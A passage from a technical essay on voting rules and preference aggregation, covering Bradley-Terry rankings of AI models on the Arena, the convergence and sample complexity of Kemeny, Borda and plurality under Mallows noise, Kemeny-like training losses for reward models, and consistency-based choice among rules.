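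The defence is weaker when schedules are unequal. The schedule affects only the precision of the scores if the model is true, but it can decide who comes first if the model is false. In the opening example, suppose that C and A had met 300 times instead of 30, with C still winning two-thirds. The fit would rank C first, B second and A last, and would predict that B beats A 57% of the time, although A won 20 of their 30 comparisons. If instead A and B had met 300 times, A would come first and B last. The schedule can also change the order when there is no cycle. If the five-voter example had 500 comparisons between A and B, still split 3 to 2, the fit would put A above B. Tang and colleagues warn that Elo can fail to give a consistent order under arbitrary matchmaking, even in transitive data, although methods that predict better usually also order pairs better.

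The evidence from the Arena so far supports the model's defenders on the leaderboard order, but its critics on the odds between related models. Bakshi and colleagues corrected for related models and ties with four to six extra parameters, and the order barely changed. Without the correction, however, the odds between related models were about 9% too close to even on held-out votes, and the correction roughly halved this error. A lab needs these odds to judge whether its new version beats the old one. When the researchers froze the correction and applied it to newer models, the improvement in head-to-head odds was too small to establish, so direct votes between the two versions are still the safer guide.

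Two checks on existing votes would help settle the rest. One is to list the cycles in a random half of the votes and compare the number that reappear in the other half with the number expected by chance. The other is to refit the scores with equal weight on every pair, as if all pairs had met equally often. If the order changes by more than sampling error would explain, the model's misfit is affecting the ranking.

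New votes could answer the question more directly. Suppose the site collected 2,500 votes, not counting ties, for each of the 45 pairings of its top ten models. A 52% win rate would then be two standard errors from an even split, and the total of 112,500 votes would be smaller than the 2025 release that Bakshi and colleagues used. If vector ratings fitted to half of the new votes predicted the other half better than single scores did, the critics would be right about the models that matter most. If they did not, any remaining cycles would be too weak to justify a more complicated ranking.

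## Third disagreement: how often the choice of rule changes the result

The disputes about voters and about the Bradley-Terry model affect a group's decision only if different voting rules give different results. As a benchmark, if a large electorate ranks three alternatives completely at random, there is a Condorcet winner 91% of the time, and the Borda count elects a different alternative in about a tenth of those cases. If the ballots are noisy reports of one true ranking, as in the Mallows model, such conflicts disappear as the number of votes grows.

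### Why the rules converge

In 2014, Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that the Kemeny rule and both Bayes estimators for the top loss converge in this way. Their proof works by exchanging two alternatives on a ballot. Let c be the best alternative in the true ranking, and let a and b be any two others. If a ballot ranks c above b and b above a, exchanging c and a produces a ballot that disagrees with the true ranking on more pairs and is therefore less probable. Adding up over all such ballots shows that c beats b more often than a does. A similar exchange shows that c beats each rival more than half the time.

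With enough votes, the observed shares come close to these probabilities. Then c is the Condorcet winner, so it comes first in the Kemeny ranking. In the Condorcet noise model, the probability that an alternative is best is a product with one factor for each opponent, and c's factors are larger than a's, so c is more likely to be best. In the Mallows model, swapping c and a in any ranking that puts c first gives a ranking that puts a first and fits the ballots worse, so the rankings that put c first have a larger total probability than those that put a first.

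How soon this happens depends on the noise. With Mallows voters, a majority orders two neighbouring alternatives correctly 97.5% of the time once there are about 30 votes if φ is 0.5, 310 if it is 0.8 and 5,800 if it is 0.95.

### How many votes each rule needs

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) show in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* that the Kemeny rule, with ties broken at random, needs the fewest Mallows votes to recover the whole true ranking. This holds for any number of alternatives and any required accuracy.

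Several other rules are nearly as efficient. Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and some others always return the majority order when the majorities form a ranking. For all of them, the number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, and no rule can do better than that. The chance that a majority gets a given pair wrong falls exponentially with the number of votes, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of alternatives. At φ = 0.5, this argument guarantees the right ranking with probability 95% from 123 votes for ten alternatives and 208 votes for a hundred. (The published proof has a constant that is too small by a factor of four, which these figures correct.)

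Plurality does far worse, because it ignores everything below first place. In the Mallows model, each alternative comes first φ times as often as the one just above it in the true ranking. With 20 alternatives and φ = 0.5, the worst one comes first on about one ballot in a million, so plurality would need around a million ballots to tell the bottom two apart. Finding only the winner is much easier, since the best alternative comes first twice as often as the second best. The form of the ballot can also affect how many ballots are needed. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* finds that with approval ballots, this number grows only polynomially with the number of alternatives if each voter approves a random number of them.

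For the Borda count, Caragiannis and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows slightly faster than the square of the number of alternatives. The bound is probably loose, because at a fixed φ Mallows voters seldom move an alternative far from its true place, so the difference in points between two neighbours varies little from ballot to ballot.

With few votes, rules based on majorities and rules based on places can still conflict. In the paper's example, four voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, a, c, three rank b, c, a, and two rank c, a, b. The majority order is a, b, c. But b has more first places and more top-two places than a, so every scoring rule puts b first. The conflict depends on very close contests, since a beats both b and c by only 6 to 5.

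### When the truth is a cycle

If the truth is not a ranking, the rules can keep disagreeing however many votes are collected. Azari Soufiani and colleagues consider five alternatives in a circle, each truly better than the next two. They prove that, as votes accumulate, the chance that the Bayes estimator for the Condorcet noise model elects a different alternative from the Kemeny rule does not shrink to zero. The Mallows estimator eventually agrees with Kemeny, because the best-fitting ranking's lead over the others grows roughly with the square root of the number of votes, until that ranking has almost all the probability.

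All five alternatives have the same expected record, so random variation decides which one leads, and the two rules respond to that variation differently. Suppose that a beats b by 20 votes and c by 10 but loses to d and e by 20 each, that e beats b by 30, and that the other five margins (b over c and d, c over d and e, d over e) are 40. The Condorcet-model rule in effect counts only the winner's own defeats, which total 40 votes for a and at least 50 for every other alternative, so it elects a. The Kemeny rule also counts the majorities overridden in ranking the other four. The best ranking with a first is a, b, c, d, e, which overrides a's two defeats and e's win over b, for a total of 70. The ranking b, c, d, e, a overrides only 60, so Kemeny elects b.

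The simulations drew votes from this circular truth, using 20 electorate sizes from 100 to 2,000 votes, three noise levels (φ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), and 1,500 profiles for each combination. The two rules chose different winners in about 30% of profiles for most electorate sizes when φ was 0.1 or 0.5, and in about 10% when φ was 0.9. In 10,000 profiles of 100 votes from a Mallows model with five alternatives, the two rules always chose the same winner.

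The rules disagree less often at φ = 0.9 because the sample is too small to show the cycle reliably, not because noise makes them more compatible. Even with 2,000 votes, the expected margin on each pair is only about 35 votes, less than its standard deviation of about 45. Chance therefore often replaces the cycle with a Condorcet winner, which both rules elect. With many more votes, the rules would probably disagree more often.

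These simulations used an approximation to the Condorcet-model rule, because the exact probabilities can be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The approximate rule elects the alternative whose defeats have the smallest total margin, as the exact rule does when φ is close to 0. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that it almost always matches the exact rule once there are enough votes. But it is rough for small electorates at φ = 0.9, where a ten-vote win contributes a factor of 0.74 to the exact probability rather than a factor close to 1.

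The 30% figure is also a poor measure of how much is lost by choosing the wrong rule. Every possible winner has the same top loss and the same Borda loss, as with a cycle of three alternatives. If one alternative is truly better than all the others, the exchange argument still works even when the others form a cycle, and all three rules elect that alternative given enough votes.

### Training losses that imitate voting rules

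A developer who fits scores to comparisons may never explicitly choose a voting rule, but the choice of training loss can have the same effect. It changes the scores themselves, unlike the decision-theoretic loss, which changes what a group does with the same posterior.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, propose a training loss that imitates the Kemeny rule. When a voter prefers a to b, the loss is

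σ( (u(b) − u(a)) / τ ),

where τ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss changes. The loss is near 0 if a's score is much higher than b's, and near 1 if it is much lower, so the total roughly counts the disagreements between the scores and the votes. In the five-voter example with τ = 1, scores of 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C give a total of 4.04. Exchanging the scores of A and B gives 5.00. Minimising this loss therefore puts A first. The Bradley-Terry loss puts B first, because its penalty for a wrongly ordered pair keeps growing with the gap in scores.

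Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner always gets the highest score under their loss. They tested the loss on 865 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. On average, the resulting rankings put at most 4.3% of pairs in a different order from the Kemeny ranking.

The drawback is that training can stall. If B starts at 10, A at 5 and C at 0, the slope moving the scores of A and B towards the right order is only 0.007, compared with about 3 under the Bradley-Terry loss. Hollender and Kraiczy's impossibility theorem for restricted reward models covers only strictly convex losses, so it does not apply to this loss. But convexity also makes the Bradley-Terry loss easy to minimise when each alternative has its own score.

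An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, bring the same idea to reward models. They call this loss Soft Kemeny and add another, Soft Copeland. For a gap Δ between the scores of the first and second alternatives, the Soft Copeland loss is

−y tanh( β(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2) ) + λΔ²/2.

Here y is 1 if the voter prefers the first alternative and −1 otherwise. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, β controls how quickly it does so, and λ penalises large gaps.

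The Soft Copeland and Soft Kemeny losses were compared with Bradley-Terry on simulated preferences among 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, each with its own free score. The preferences were transitive, sharply transitive, nearly tied or cyclic. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry did. Soft Copeland recovered the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, while Bradley-Terry failed to recover it in the cyclic and nearly tied cases. When the simulation mixed voters with different utilities, Soft Kemeny always elected the Condorcet winner if there was one, but Bradley-Terry often did not.

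An and colleagues report that the Bradley-Terry ranking stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when preferences were transitive. This is puzzling because, if the chance of winning rises with the difference in utility and all pairs are compared equally often, the Borda, Kemeny and Bradley-Terry orders are the same given enough data. The reported gap must then come from something other than the voting rule, such as sampling error or incomplete training.

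The name Soft Copeland is also misleading. As β grows and λ shrinks, the loss tends to −1 for each agreement with a voter and 1 for each disagreement, so the Kemeny ranking minimizes the total. This total gives more weight to larger margins, whereas Copeland's rule counts each majority once, whatever its size. If λ is large instead, the scores follow the total margins, which gives the Borda order when schedules are equal. The experiments therefore support a contrast between Borda-like and Kemeny-like training losses, but they do not show that every classical rule has its own training loss.

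### Protection against the worst case

In *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015) try to avoid relying on any one noise model. They assume only that the ballots' average distance from the true ranking is at most t, where distance is the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings order differently. Any ranking within an average distance t of the ballots could then be the true one. Their rule chooses the ranking that minimizes the greatest distance to any of these possible true rankings.

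For the five voters, the average distances are 0.8 for A, B, C; 1.0 for B, A, C; and 1.2 for B, C, A. If t is 0.9, only A, B, C is possible, and A wins. If t is 1.2, all three are possible, and the rule selects B, A, C because it is one pair away from each of the other two, while they are two pairs away from each other. So this method also requires an assumption about the amount of noise, but not about its shape.

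The new rule's result is never more than 2t from the truth, even with very few votes. Any two possible truths are within an average distance t of the same ballots, so they are at most 2t apart. The Kemeny ranking has the same guarantee because it has the smallest average distance from the ballots and so is always a possible truth. If the group sets t too low, the new rule's guarantee weakens to four times the true average error.

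Procaccia and colleagues tested the rule on the dots and puzzles that Mao and colleagues had used, with 40 profiles of about 20 votes at each difficulty level. The rule made smaller errors than eleven common rules when t was set to the true average error. A real group would not know that error. At the difficulty level where the researchers varied t, the rule kept its advantage with a moderate overestimate but sometimes lost it with an underestimate.

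### Choosing the rule that repeats its answer

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses the ballots to choose from a list of acceptable rules. Its method splits the voters at random into two groups, applies each rule to both, and counts the pairs of alternatives that the two rankings order differently, with ties counting as half. It repeats this over many splits and chooses the rule with the lowest average count. The list has to exclude rules that favour particular alternatives, since ranking the alternatives alphabetically, for example, would always give both groups the same result.

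The method worked on simulated data, where the true ranking was known. The most consistent rule also came closest to the true ranking. This was the Kemeny rule on Mallows data and the Plackett-Luce fit on Plackett-Luce data.

The researchers then applied it to 25 American city elections with between 2,477 and 262,312 voters and 4 to 25 candidates. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave the same ranking for both groups in every split, but which rule did so varied between elections. The cities had all used instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, and in some elections this was the least consistent rule tested.

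In two rounds of peer review for a radio telescope, with more than 1,600 proposals each, the Borda count and the Plackett-Luce fit were about equally consistent and the Kemeny rule was clearly worse. The Kemeny rule may have done worse partly because the search for its ranking stopped after 15 minutes per split. In Formula One racing, the points systems introduced in 2003 and 2010 were each more consistent than the one before, although the comparison covers different seasons.

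Consistency does not settle which answer is right. Suppose 3,000 voters rank A, B, C and 2,000 rank B, C, A. In practically every random split of these voters, both parts elect A under the Kemeny rule and B under the Borda count, so the method cannot choose between the two rules. Berker and colleagues also show that moving a candidate up on some ballots can make the method switch to a rule that ranks the candidate lower, even if no rule on the list would penalise the candidate for the change when used alone.

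### When the choice matters

Splitting the voters is still a useful check when two rules disagree. If each rule's winner changes from one split to the next, the votes are too few or too noisy to settle such a close contest, and the natural remedy is to collect more. This usually happens with small groups or very noisy judgements. If the majorities form a stable cycle, more votes will confirm the cycle but will not produce a Condorcet winner, so the group has to decide which majorities to override.

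The case of the 5,000 voters is different because there is no cycle and each rule's answer is stable. Under the Mallows model, the rules would almost certainly agree with this many votes unless voters were judging nearly at random, but these voters unanimously rank B above C. The disagreement between the rules is therefore evidence that the ballots are not Mallows-type reports of a single ranking. Voters may find B and C easier to tell apart than A and B, as a model with scores allows, or they may want different things. The first explanation favours B. Under the second, the group must decide whether a majority's first choice should win over an alternative that nobody ranks last.
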